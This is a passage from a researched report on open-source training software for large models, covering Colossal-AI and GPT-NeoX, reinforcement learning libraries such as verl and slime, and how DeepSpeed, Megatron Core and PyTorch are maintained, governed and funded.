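The 2.76 figure, which became Colossal-AI's headline result, comes from an image model on GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory, where the two-dimensional split left room for a batch four times as large. Each GPU was also in its own server, so all of Megatron-LM's all-reduces had to cross the network. Neither paper compared the new split with NVIDIA's usual layout of tensor parallelism inside a server and a pipeline between servers. The results support only the claim that a two-dimensional split helps when tensor parallelism has to run over slow or uneven links, which has become less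 common as NVLink groups have grown.

Colossal-AI can also arrange the chips in stacked squares or a cube. These arrangements work only with certain numbers of chips, such as 8 or 64. On the 64 P100s, the stacked squares were 1.07 times as fast as Megatron-LM's split and the cube was 1.86 times as fast. Both were much slower than the plain square.

Colossal-AI's sequence parallelism, another of the group's ideas, was closer to what large runs use today. It is an early form of context parallelism that passes the attention inputs among the chips. With BERT-Base, a small language model, it was up to 1.43 times as fast as Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. Unlike tensor parallelism or DeepSpeed's Ulysses, it can use more chips than the model has attention heads.

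### The memory manager

Colossal-AI's alternative to ZeRO-Offload is a memory manager named Gemini. ZeRO-Offload always runs the optimizer step on the CPU, whereas Gemini tracks free GPU memory during training and offloads only what does not fit. The GPU then updates the parameters it still holds, and the CPU updates the rest. *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training large models with a single GPU, cites Gemini among earlier work.

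Gemini also saves memory by writing each gradient over the 16-bit parameter it was computed for. The parameter is no longer needed once the chip has computed its gradient during the backward pass, because the optimizer works from the 32-bit copy. This saves 2 bytes per parameter, or 20 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion parameters. Gemini groups the data into large chunks to speed up transfers.

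Li and colleagues compared this with stage 3 of DeepSpeed on up to eight A100s. With a 10-billion-parameter model and a batch size of only 4, DeepSpeed moved all the model states to CPU memory even though the GPUs had space for some of them, and Colossal-AI was faster. A 13-billion-parameter model with 32 sequences per GPU nearly filled the memory under both systems, and Colossal-AI was 1.33 times as fast on eight GPUs. This result is more convincing than the 2.76 figure because both systems used the same batch size and hardware. However, it is several years old, and DeepSpeed's SuperOffload now also keeps some of the updates on the GPU.

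### Releases, commits and users

Both libraries still exist, but they are developed more slowly than DeepSpeed and Megatron Core. GPT-NeoX's last numbered release, 2.0, came out in March 2023. Earlier versions depended on DeeperSpeed, EleutherAI's fork of an old DeepSpeed version, so they could not use newer DeepSpeed features. Version 2.0 works with DeepSpeed itself. When a change in DeepSpeed breaks GPT-NeoX, the developers propose a fix to DeepSpeed and keep it in their fork in the meantime, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gpt-neox*.

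Development continued without new version numbers. The library gained support for AMD's MI250X GPUs and mixture-of-experts models in March 2024. That October, *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* (Mahan, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) announced tools for training models further after their initial training, developed with the company SynthLabs. Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox* counts 73 commits (recorded changes to the code) by 23 people in the year to about mid-2025, out of 1,885 since the start. The library's latest commit dates from 19 May 2026, according to beam's *Is EleutherAI/gpt-neox still actively maintained?* (2026). Beam labels the project "dying", which is harsh for a library that received a change three months earlier, but the project is in decline. EleutherAI still lists GPT-NeoX as part of its current work, but the models it names as trained with the library date mostly from 2022 to 2024, and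 there is little public evidence of large new ones since.

Version 0.5.0 of Colossal-AI came out on 4 June 2025 and was still the latest release at the end of May 2026, according to Gitpedia's *ColossalAI*. Ecosyste.ms lists only five changes in it, including an update for a newer version of Hugging Face's Transformers. The last substantial additions in the release notes were expert and pipeline parallelism for DeepSeek-V3, which the developers added in February 2025 (SourceForge, 2025).

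Colossal-AI has about 41,000 stars on GitHub, more than five times as many as GPT-NeoX, but stars don't show that anyone trains models with the library. Evidence of use is more modest. *First Attentions Last* (2025), a paper on making tensor parallelism more efficient, used Colossal-AI for its experiments on two to eight GPUs, including one with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

### What each kind of maintainer needs

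A training library needs steady maintenance even without new methods, because PyTorch, chips and popular models keep changing. In September 2024, GPT-NeoX's developers still tested it on Python 3.8, released in 2019, and its mixture-of-experts support did not yet work with pipeline parallelism. A model like DeepSeek-V3 is very hard to train efficiently without combining the two.

A non-profit like EleutherAI has to find both computers and developers. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, and Stability AI later provided a second cluster. The developers are harder to replace, because four accounts made 60% of all commits. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, and it says its focus broadened from training models to studying them once others began to release large models. It therefore needs either its own research projects that require training from scratch, or partners such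 as SynthLabs that add the features they need themselves.

A university group earns credit for new methods and the papers about them, but little for supporting the next model family. A company can pay for that work. The Colossal-AI paper lists eight authors, seven affiliated with HPC-AI Tech and one, You, with the university. Because anyone may use the library for free, the company has to sell something else, such as computing time or support, that depends on the library enough to justify maintaining it. The year without a release suggests that maintenance had become less of a priority, though the company may have kept working on code that it did not publish.

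NVIDIA has neither problem with Megatron Core. It owns the test machines, and each improvement makes its chips more useful to customers. But a large company's support depends on its own needs, as FairScale users found when Meta moved its effort to PyTorch.

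## How do reinforcement learning libraries build on them?

The training libraries described so far were designed mainly for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model writes its own answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Companies use RL, for example, to teach models to reason through mathematics or to work as agents that use tools over many steps.

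Reinforcement learning (RL) libraries need different software for writing answers than for training on them. In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in one forward pass. When a model writes an answer, it has to run once for every new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang specialize in this. They work on many answers at once and store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. They don't train the model, so an RL library runs an inference engine alongside a training library and has to keep their two copies of the model in sync.

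### One training cycle

Many RL libraries offer GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 RL libraries, uses an example with 64 questions and 8 answers to each. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The inference engine writes 512 answers. For each token, the library records the probability the model gave it.
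2. A program scores the answers. In mathematics it might give 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. An agent gets its score when it finishes the task.
3. The library subtracts the average score for each question. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight get the same score, the differences are zero and the question teaches the model nothing.
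4. The training library runs the forward and backward passes on the answers. The optimizer then makes the tokens in the positive answers more likely and those in the negative answers less likely.
5. The library sends the updated parameters, which RL developers usually call weights, to the inference engine.

Generation often takes the longest. According to Hugging Face, a 32-billion-parameter model generates about 1,200 tokens per second in total on one H100. The 512 answers take 14 minutes if each has 2,000 tokens and 3.7 hours if each has 32,000. Training on the longer answers would take roughly 2.2 GPU-hours at six FLOPs per parameter per token and an MFU of 40%, so generation accounts for over 60% of the combined time. A forward pass needs only two FLOPs per parameter per token, but at this speed the GPU runs at about 8% of its peak because it has to read the parameters from memory again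 for each new token and does little arithmetic with them.

In the cheapest setup, the inference engine and the training library take turns on the same GPUs. In larger runs, each has its own GPUs and a queue connects them, so the engine can generate new answers while the library trains the model on earlier ones. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA library that works this way. In the paper's test, this asynchronous training completed 12,000 updates 2.4 times as fast as taking turns did.

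The drawback is that some answers come from an older version of the model. Libraries limit how old answers may be, discard those that are too old, or correct for the difference between the two versions. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 when writing it and now gives it 0.3, the correction multiplies that token's influence by 1.5. Libraries typically cap this factor so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update.

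### The main libraries

| Library | Maintainer | Training library | Inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | verl-project, started at ByteDance | FSDP, FSDP2 or Megatron Core | vLLM, SGLang or Transformers |
| slime | THUDM, a group at Tsinghua University | Megatron Core | SGLang |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | FSDP2 or Megatron Core | vLLM, SGLang or Megatron Core |
| Molt | NVIDIA | FSDP2 | vLLM |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | FSDP2 | vLLM |
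| TRL | Hugging Face | DeepSpeed or FSDP | vLLM or Transformers |
| OpenRLHF | OpenRLHF's own developers | DeepSpeed | vLLM |

verl is the best known, with almost 20,000 stars on GitHub in March 2026, more than twice as many as any other library in Hugging Face's survey. The *verl* project page names ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview version of Doubao-1.5-pro among the models trained with it, both from early 2025. A newer example is *MintAct* (2026), an agent that operates graphical interfaces, whose developers built their asynchronous training system on verl.

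slime is younger but has the clearest record with very large models. According to the *slime* project page, it handled RL for every main GLM release from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The model report *GLM-5* (2026) confirms this for GLM-5 and adds that slime let the team train on many kinds of tasks without a separate fork for each. Other developers have already built on slime. The company RadixArk extends it in Miles, and the vLLM project maintains vime, which replaces SGLang with vLLM.

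NVIDIA used NeMo RL for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, and in June 2026 it added Nemotron 3 Ultra to the list.

The other libraries are mostly designed to be easy to use or change. Anyscale's *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* describes OpenRLHF as one of the earliest popular libraries and says it influenced many later ones. TRL integrates closely with Hugging Face's other tools, but in March 2026 it still alternated strictly between generation and training, and its developers were working on an asynchronous version. In a talk, Brown, Prime Intellect's head of applied research, explained that the company pairs prime-rl with verifiers, a second open-source library that supplies the tasks and scoring.

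An RL library inherits the limits of the training library it is built on. OpenRLHF relies on stage 3 of ZeRO, so with a mixture-of-experts model every GPU has to gather every expert. NVIDIA found that in the original PyTorch version of NeMo RL, large models needed so much recomputation of activations that training steps became "infeasibly slow", and added Megatron Core as an alternative.

However, Megatron Core makes an RL library harder to change. Hu and colleagues counted about 62,000 lines of RL code in verl and 25,000 in slime, compared with 7,200 in OpenRLHF and 9,200 in Molt. Molt adds tensor, expert and context parallelism to FSDP2 and reached 92% of slime's speed, which suggests that PyTorch's tools are now nearly as fast as Megatron Core. There is less evidence at full scale. Molt comes with settings for training GLM-5.2 on 256 GPUs, but the long run that Hu and colleagues describe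 used a model with 30 billion parameters.

### Answers of unequal length

Suppose seven of the eight answers to a question have 1,000 tokens and the last has 32,000. The library cannot calculate the average score until the last answer is complete. If generation and training alternate, all the training GPUs wait for that one answer. An asynchronous library trains on other questions in the meantime.

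Unequal answer lengths also cause problems during training. Libraries pack short answers together so that each micro-batch has about the same number of tokens, but the amount of computation can still differ. Attention relates each token to the others in the same answer, so one answer of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much arithmetic for attention as 32 answers of 1,000 tokens.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends estimating the work in each micro-batch from the squares of its sequence lengths, then ordering the micro-batches from light to heavy and back to light. Neighbouring micro-batches then take similar times, so chips wait less for one another. The light ones run while the pipeline fills and empties, which shortens its idle time. Megatron Core can also choose the degree of context parallelism for each micro-batch, which avoids communication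 that long answers need but short ones don't.

### Converting models with Megatron Bridge

Most open models are available in Hugging Face's format, which inference engines are built to load. Megatron Core builds models from its own components and arranges the parameters differently. Megatron Bridge converts models between the two formats, and verl, slime and NeMo RL all use this approach.

In an attention block with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, every four query heads share one key head and one value head. Hugging Face's format has separate matrices for queries, keys and values. Megatron Core joins them into one, ordered so that cutting it into eight parts gives each GPU four query heads and the key and value heads they share. At the start of a run, the bridge translates the model's settings, renames and joins the matrices, and gives each GPU its part. To export the model,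 it collects the parts, separates the three matrices and restores their Hugging Face names. In pretraining this export can wait until the end, but in RL it happens every time the inference engine needs new weights.

Each new family of models needs its own translation code, and developers first have to write any component that Megatron Core lacks. Hu and colleagues point out that the attention code for DeepSeek-V3 takes 1,779 lines in Megatron Core, where it also handles parallelism, and 274 in the library that Molt uses. Molt needs no translation code because it trains models in Hugging Face's layout. NeMo RL can also avoid translation by having Megatron Core generate the answers as well as train the model.

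### Moving weights to the inference engine

Even with the format settled, the two programs usually divide the model differently. Eight training GPUs might each hold 512 rows of a 4,096-row matrix, while four inference GPUs each need 1,024. The first inference GPU needs data from only two training GPUs, but a simple program would send the whole matrix to all four inference GPUs, and each would discard three quarters of it.

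*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that works out which piece belongs where, sends only that piece and spreads the traffic evenly. In the best case among many setups, it cut the average time that GPUs stood idle by a factor of 42 compared with a leading open-source RL library. Existing methods already worked well in some setups.

Training fewer parameters also reduces the traffic. LoRA freezes the original model and trains small additional matrices. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the full weights take 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format, while Hugging Face puts typical LoRA matrices at about 50 megabytes. LoRA also saves memory, because frozen parameters need no gradients or optimizer values. In December 2025, verl's developers reported that Mind Lab had used verl and Megatron Bridge to train a trillion-parameter model with LoRA on 64 H800s. Those GPUs have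 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 5.1 terabytes in total. That is enough to hold the model's 2 terabytes of 16-bit parameters, but not the 16 terabytes of model states in ordinary training.

The library also has to handle unfinished answers when new weights arrive. Some libraries let the engine finish them first, which can take minutes. ServiceNow's PipelineRL changes the weights between two tokens and interrupts generation for only a few milliseconds. An answer can then start under one version of the model and end under another, so the library needs the recorded probability of each token to correct for the difference.

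### When a token goes to different experts

The inference engine and the training library use different routines for the same calculations, so their results can differ slightly because of rounding. In most models this changes a token's probability only a little, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can also change which experts process the token. For example, the inference engine may calculate a score of 0.3001 for expert 13 and 0.3000 for expert 2 and choose expert 13, while the training library gets the opposite order and chooses expert 2. The token's probability can then change substantially even though both programs have the same weights. The correction for older answers would treat this as a change in the model, which can make training unstable.

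Router replay prevents the mismatch by recording which experts the inference engine used for each token and having the training library use the same ones. An outside contributor added this feature to Megatron Core, and verl and Molt also support it. Smaller rounding differences remain, so verl's developers also offer vexact, in which the inference engine and the training library share one definition of the model and use routines whose results do not depend on the batch.

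### What Ray does

An RL run may include hundreds of inference engines, a training job across many servers, and thousands of processes that run code or simulate websites for agents. Ray starts these parts and passes data between them. Each part is an "actor", a separate process for which the developer specifies the number of GPUs and CPUs. Ray assigns it to a machine with enough of them free and can restart it if it fails. The training library still handles collective operations within its own group of GPUs.

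Ray also saves memory when it passes data. An agent that works with a computer screen may produce many screenshots per task. In Molt, the screenshots stay on the server that produced them, and the queue carries only references to them. Each training process then fetches the data it needs, so no single process has to hold the whole batch.

Half of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey use Ray, including verl, slime and NeMo RL. Others, such as prime-rl, coordinate their parts in ordinary Python, which is easier to debug but leaves more of the scheduling and recovery to their developers. Anyscale, whose co-founder Robert Nishihara helped create Ray, gave the project to the PyTorch Foundation in 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*.

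In July 2026 the PyTorch Foundation named three recent models built with Ray: Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The foundation did not specify in the announcement what Ray did for each model. Ray can also prepare data or coordinate pretraining, so these models may not have used it for reinforcement learning.

*Ray Summit 2026* (Wang, 2026) reports that Ray coordinated reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Ultra across more than 3,000 GPUs. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Placing actors that communicate with each other in the same NVLink group made each cycle 13% faster on the same hardware.

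Microsoft's AI division uses Ray for data generation, pretraining and RL, and it had to modify Ray for its largest jobs. Starting 32,000 worker processes took 89 seconds with Ray's standard connection software and less than 35 with a replacement that Microsoft's engineers wrote.

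## Who maintains these libraries today?

All six projects below are free to use under permissive licences, but the organizations behind them differ widely, and some still do much more work on them than others.

| Project | Originator | Formal owner | Main maintainers' employers | Licence | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed | Microsoft | PyTorch Foundation | Snowflake, Anyscale, Intel | Apache 2.0 | Active |
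| Megatron Core | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | BSD and Apache 2.0 | Very active |
| PyTorch, with TorchTitan | Meta | PyTorch Foundation | Meta, among others | BSD | Very active |
| FairScale | Meta | Meta | None active | BSD | Last change in April 2025 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | EleutherAI | EleutherAI | Apache 2.0 | Slow, last known change in May 2026 |
| Colossal-AI | National University of Singapore group | HPC-AI Tech | HPC-AI Tech | Apache 2.0 | Slow, last known release in June 2025 |

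The formal owner controls the project's name and official repository but may not own all the code, because contributors often keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone. The people who review and fix the code may work elsewhere, as DeepSpeed's maintainers do.

### DeepSpeed after Microsoft

Microsoft gave DeepSpeed to LF AI & Data, a branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which accepted it as an "incubation" project. The developers then began moving the code from Microsoft's GitHub account to the project's own, according to LF AI & Data's *DeepSpeed Home*. On 7 May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation, another branch of the Linux Foundation, opened to projects other than PyTorch. Its Technical Advisory Council accepted DeepSpeed and the inference engine vLLM as the first two (PyTorch Foundation, 2025).

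In July 2026, DeepSpeed's rules for contributors still included Microsoft's code of conduct, with a Microsoft address for questions, but most of the team had left the company. In 2023, WANT, a workshop on neural network training, listed Olatunji Ruwase as a co-founder of DeepSpeed who managed research on it at Microsoft. Ruwase now works at Snowflake, a data company, as does Yuxiong He, another founder. Junhua Wang, who also helped found the team, is a vice president at Alibaba Cloud.

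DeepSpeed's developers must sign off each commit with a name and an email address, so the repository's log often shows who employs them. When the project changed its GitHub address in 2025, Ruwase and Logan Adams signed off the commit with Microsoft email addresses. In 2026, Ruwase used a Snowflake email address, Masahiro Tanaka an Anyscale one and Guokai Ma an Intel one.

Tanaka, Ruwase and Ma do much of the largest work on DeepSpeed. Navigara's *DeepSpeed* (2026), an automated analysis of the project's commits since January 2025, ranks the ten with the most impact, of which Tanaka and Ruwase wrote four each and Ma wrote two. It also credits Tanaka with 33% of all commits, but the true share is probably lower, because the analysis counts only six engineers and the commit log lists many more.

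Tanaka's top-ranked commit, from July 2026, brought a version of Megatron's Parallel Folding to DeepSpeed, so attention and expert layers can now divide the same GPUs differently. Other commits in the ranking are repairs too minor for a research paper. DeepSpeed recorded the size of a gradient group as −1 if the group contained invalid values. When it combined several groups, it squared their sizes, which turned −1 into 1. The optimizer then treated the invalid group as valid and updated the model with it. Ruwase fixed this in October 2026.

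Outsiders also contribute, sometimes substantially. One added support for GPUs from the Chinese company Biren, the ninth kind of hardware on DeepSpeed's list. Another extended automatic sequence parallelism to models that process images as well as text, a goal on the project's roadmap. Ma co-authored both changes, which suggests that maintainers do more than approve or reject contributions.

Ruwase did the same for Wing Lian of Axolotl, a fine-tuning project. Lian had written code that moves stored activations to CPU memory while the GPU keeps computing, and wanted to add it to DeepSpeed. Ruwase answered the reviewers' objections, added tests and extended the method to DeepSpeed's older way of storing activations. In a small benchmark, the new method cut peak memory by 58% and made each step about 6% longer. The existing method saved as much memory but made steps almost seven times as long.

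AI tools now write some of the code. All four of Ruwase's ranked commits credit Cursor, an AI coding tool, as a co-author. Navigara's score for output per engineer rose sixfold between early 2025 and November 2026, though such scores depend heavily on how they weight different kinds of work.

Testing is a weaker point. DeepSpeed runs its automatic tests on GPUs rented from Amazon Web Services and Modal, and it is unclear who pays for them. Stas Bekman, a contributor, complained in 2026 that the tests took hours and wasted money, since most changes affect only a small part of the code. He had Claude Opus 4.8 write a system that picks the tests relevant to each change. He expected this to save 95% to 99% of the time and cost in most cases, but warned that the system looked so complicated that people might need AI to maintain it.

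When Ruwase repaired a batch of failing tests that November, three of the automatic test runs were switched off. The full suite of more than 5,000 tests took almost four hours on four H200 GPUs, but the equivalent run on Amazon's machines was limited to three hours. The PyTorch Foundation has not solved this problem for DeepSpeed, and in February 2026 it still listed running more projects' tests on shared machines among its future priorities (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

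DeepSpeed has continued even though its founders left the company that created it. No single company can now close it down, but its progress depends on a handful of people whose employers let them spend time on it. Snowflake, Anyscale and Intel could each stop allowing this without asking the foundation.

### Megatron Core in public view

NVIDIA owns Megatron Core, employs its main developers and supplies the machines. Until December 2025, it developed the library internally and published the results. Since then, it has promised that all development and testing will happen in the open, and it invites outsiders to report bugs, suggest features and submit code.

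The change lets outsiders see and comment on a proposal before it becomes part of a release, but it does not give them a vote, and NVIDIA still governs the library alone. According to NVIDIA's notes for version 0.18.0, from June 2026, each part of the library has designated reviewers, called "code owners". The reviewers for the directory of basic model components are a group within NVIDIA's GitHub organization. The company also keeps a rota of engineers on call.

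Some of the testing infrastructure is still internal to NVIDIA. The same release notes mention a script that starts tests on the company's own A100, H100 and GB200 clusters, and fixes to tests on a separate GitLab server. Outside contributors can read the code for these tests but may need NVIDIA to run them. NVIDIA has also automated part of the review process by having Anthropic's Claude comment on proposed changes, and this release added a stricter mode for it.

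Outside contributions are hard to measure because the notes identify people only by their GitHub usernames. More than a dozen of these contain "nvidia" or end in "-nv", and many other NVIDIA engineers presumably use ordinary names. Important features sometimes come from outside, as router replay did, but the listed changes mostly reflect the company's own needs. Several are to the settings and tests for Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model.

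A single owner can also drop old features quickly. Version 0.18.0 removed the library's legacy code for BERT, T5 and vision models. In March 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would stop supporting Python 3.10 and told other developers to move to 3.12. In July 2026 DeepSpeed's maintainers still advertised support for Python 3.8 and later. A new feature had made DeepSpeed crash on Python 3.9 whenever a user started a training run, and nobody noticed in time, so a contributor had to find and fix the cause. NVIDIA's approach forces users to upgrade, but its engineers have fewer combinations of old software versions to test.

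### The PyTorch Foundation

Meta handed PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation in 2022. The foundation now hosts six projects, which cover most of the steps between writing a model and running it for users:

| Project | Purpose | Came from | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | General framework | Meta | 2022 |
| vLLM | Inference engine | University of California, Berkeley | May 2025 |
| DeepSpeed | Training library | Microsoft | May 2025 |
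| Ray | Coordination of many processes | Anyscale | September 2025 |
| Helion | Language for writing fast GPU routines | Meta | 2026 |
| Safetensors | File format for model parameters | Hugging Face | 2026 |

Matt White, then the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, became its chief technology officer in February 2026. Mark Collier, who founded the open-source cloud project OpenStack, succeeded him as executive director. In The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*, White said that bringing projects under one foundation gives other companies enough confidence to invest in them.

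A governing board of company representatives sets the foundation's policy and general direction. The Technical Advisory Council coordinates the projects and decides which new ones to accept. Each project's maintainers, rather than the board or the council, review ordinary code changes.

Companies get a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board by joining at the highest level. According to the foundation, this cost $150,000 a year in early 2026, on top of a Linux Foundation membership, while universities and non-profits could join for free. The foundation had 33 members that February.

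Andrew Wafaa of the chip designer Arm chairs the PyTorch Foundation's governing board. In October 2026 its other members included representatives of AMD, NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, Google, AWS, Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba Cloud, Snowflake, Hugging Face and the cloud company Nebius, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*. All of these companies except Snowflake, Hugging Face and Nebius design their own chips and need PyTorch to run well on them.

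Three of these companies are Chinese. Huawei joined the foundation in 2023. Alibaba Cloud followed in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*) and is represented by Wang, the DeepSpeed co-founder. Cambricon, which makes AI chips, joined in September. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) announced that Cambricon had joined along with Ant Group, a financial technology company that took a lower tier without a guaranteed seat. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each also have a seat on the Technical Advisory Council. The foundation counts more than 250 organizations in China that contribute to its projects.

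Membership fees are small compared with what PyTorch costs to run. In a January review by the PyTorch Foundation (2026), Luca Antiga, who chairs the Technical Advisory Council, put the cost of PyTorch's automatic tests at over $1.5 million a month. A top-level membership fee would pay for about three days of testing. Meta and AWS bear the largest shares of the cost, followed by NVIDIA, AMD and others, and the council is trying to spread it more widely. Until it succeeds, PyTorch's neutral owner will depend on a few companies that could not easily be replaced, especially Meta.

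### Changes in Meta's PyTorch team

Soumith Chintala, who had led PyTorch for almost eight years, left Meta in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that he had started planning his exit a year earlier and waited until the team could solve its hardest problems without him. He named several colleagues who would now make the decisions, including Edward Yang, Alban Desmaison, Greg Chanan, Jason Ansel and Joe Spisak. Outlook Business reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* that he later became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

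Earlier departures went less smoothly. Chintala first stepped back in 2020 and returned in 2022 when three other leaders left. One of them, Dwarak Rajagopal, now represents Snowflake on the foundation's board.

PyTorch's output since the handover supports the departing leader's description of it as a success, though he had reason to describe it that way. Developers made 4,415 commits in the second quarter of 2026. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that in the third quarter they published three releases, ending with PyTorch 2.15, and closed more than 3,000 issues in a single month. Many of those issues were a backlog from TorchScript, an older part of PyTorch, so the number reflects cleanup more than new features.

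TorchTitan has also kept growing. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) describes TitanRL, an addition for reinforcement learning. It uses the same model code for pretraining, later training and generating answers in vLLM, which should avoid much of the translation that Megatron Core needs. Another addition, Zephon, lets a run resume on a different number of GPUs without changing which data goes into each batch. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a run saved on 16 GPUs continued on 8, 32 and 64 with identical batches.

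PyTorch gives maintainer roles to individuals, who can keep them when they change jobs. PyTorch still listed Chintala as lead core maintainer in January 2026, two months after he left Meta. The role is also called "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that open-source projects use for the person with the final say.

The same list has eight active maintainers for distributed training, the part of PyTorch that contains FSDP2 and the collective operations. They include Wanchao Liang, the first author of the TorchTitan paper, and Wei Feng, who co-wrote the FSDP2 guide. Another ten are emeritus, including Yanli Zhao, the first author of the 2023 paper on FSDP.

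## Why do companies give this software away?

Meta, AWS and other companies spend large sums on PyTorch and charge nothing for it. The reasons are mostly commercial, and they depend on whether a company only releases its code, as NVIDIA has done with Megatron Core, or also donates the project to a foundation, as Microsoft did with DeepSpeed.

### Selling what the software needs

Training software needs chips to run, so companies that sell or rent out chips gain when good software is free. Economists call such products complements, because a lower price for one raises demand for the other. *Open sourcing AI*, a legal study of 60 projects by Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde, gives the example of TensorFlow, Google's general framework. Developers who build models with it need computing power, which Google rents out through its cloud business. Microsoft had a similar incentive to release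 DeepSpeed because it also sells cloud computing, and NVIDIA has one for Megatron Core because it sells chips.

A faster library does not always increase a cloud company's sales. Suppose a customer pays $2 million for the million GPU-hours it needs to train a model. If a new library makes training twice as fast, the same model costs $1 million. The cloud company earns more only if the customer more than doubles its training or the library attracts new customers. Because the code is open, customers can also run it on a competitor's machines.

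Companies with nothing else to sell have less reason to be open. One person interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that big companies have other services to offer, while a startup may have only its model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses an economic model to conclude that companies are most likely to open advanced AI systems when they own a significant but not excessive share of the applications that work with them. A company with few applications does better by charging for the system right away. One that dominates the applications gains little from outside contributors, because its own staff can contribute much more than they can.

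### Making one's own tools the standard

Meta did not sell cloud computing in April 2023, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors why it gave software away. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said it was "way better if the industry standardizes on the basic tools that we're using". When outside developers work with PyTorch, Meta can adopt their inventions without rewriting them for different software. For example, TorchTitan uses DeepEP, which DeepSeek wrote for its own purposes.

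Google released TensorFlow before Meta released PyTorch, and Microsoft released DeepSpeed, so Zuckerberg drew too simple a contrast when he said that cloud businesses gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon different incentives from Meta's. Cloud companies may want to protect the software that runs their data centres, but they also benefit from free software that gives customers a reason to rent computing capacity.

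Meta also keeps the code of specific products proprietary while opening its general infrastructure, a policy Zuckerberg described as long-standing in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). A competitor that copies PyTorch does not gain Facebook's users, and he argued that Meta loses little by sharing infrastructure because its main advantages are its data and the way it builds AI into its apps.

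### Recruiting, upkeep and reputation

Zuckerberg also named recruiting as a benefit, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. Open projects also make hiring easier, since an employer can see a contributor's work before offering a job, and the new employee already knows the tools. But the same skills are useful at other companies. When Olatunji Ruwase moved from Microsoft to Snowflake, he could keep working on DeepSpeed.

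Companies want to share upkeep because maintaining a private fork takes a lot of work. If a company gets its changes accepted into the main project, other people help to test and repair them. The project's owner also benefits, as NVIDIA did when an outside contributor wrote router replay for Megatron Core.

Reputation matters most to companies that few AI developers have heard of. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024), a maintainer at the startup behind BeyondML, a machine learning tool, says that the Linux Foundation's name gave a project immediate credibility. The foundation's name is much less useful to NVIDIA or Meta, which are already well known.

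### Research culture

Open-source AI software began largely at universities. In the doctoral thesis *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) writes that a group of researchers complained in 2007 that their field had powerful algorithms but researchers did not share the code. Others therefore had to rebuild a method before they could test or extend it. Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde add that academics tended to avoid projects that restricted access.

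Personal conviction also plays a part. Travis Oliphant created NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, as a public service and against the advice of colleagues at his university. Soumith Chintala, who led PyTorch, once said that Facebook's AI lab had the single aim of solving AI and wanted to help others work on it too. Commercial motives may still be involved, since a company can approve an idealistic employee's proposal to release software for its own reasons.

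### What donors told Osborne

Osborne's 2024 study is the most systematic evidence on donations. It covers 43 AI projects that organizations gave to the Linux Foundation's branches between May 2018 and October 2022. PyTorch went to the PyTorch Foundation and the other 42 to LF AI & Data. Osborne collected 40 of the presentations in which donors proposed their projects and 37 blog posts about those 42 donations. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire. Osborne also interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees, then sorted the reasons they gave into themes.

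The questionnaire asked which reasons were important. The counts below assume that all 16 people answered every question.

| Reason for donating | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attract new contributors | 100% | 16 |
| Increase adoption | 88% | 14 |
| Use the foundation's support services | 87% | 14 |
| Adopt open governance | 81% | 13 |
| Improve the company's reputation | 75% | 12 |
| Speed up development | 69% | 11 |
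| Influence industry standards | 63% | 10 |

The order of the reasons is uncertain because, with so few people, one answer changes a result by six percentage points. Seven people said managers had made the decision, six said developers had, and two said it was made by people who held both roles.

Osborne's taxonomy therefore separates the interests of individuals from those of their employers. Its main entries are:

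| Kind of motive | Individual developers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Giving back, personal reputation | Open governance, giving back, company reputation |
| Economic | Career, help from the foundation | New contributors, lower costs, more sources of funding, recruiting |
| Technological | Keeping the project alive, better collaboration tools | Adoption, faster innovation, better software, shared standards |
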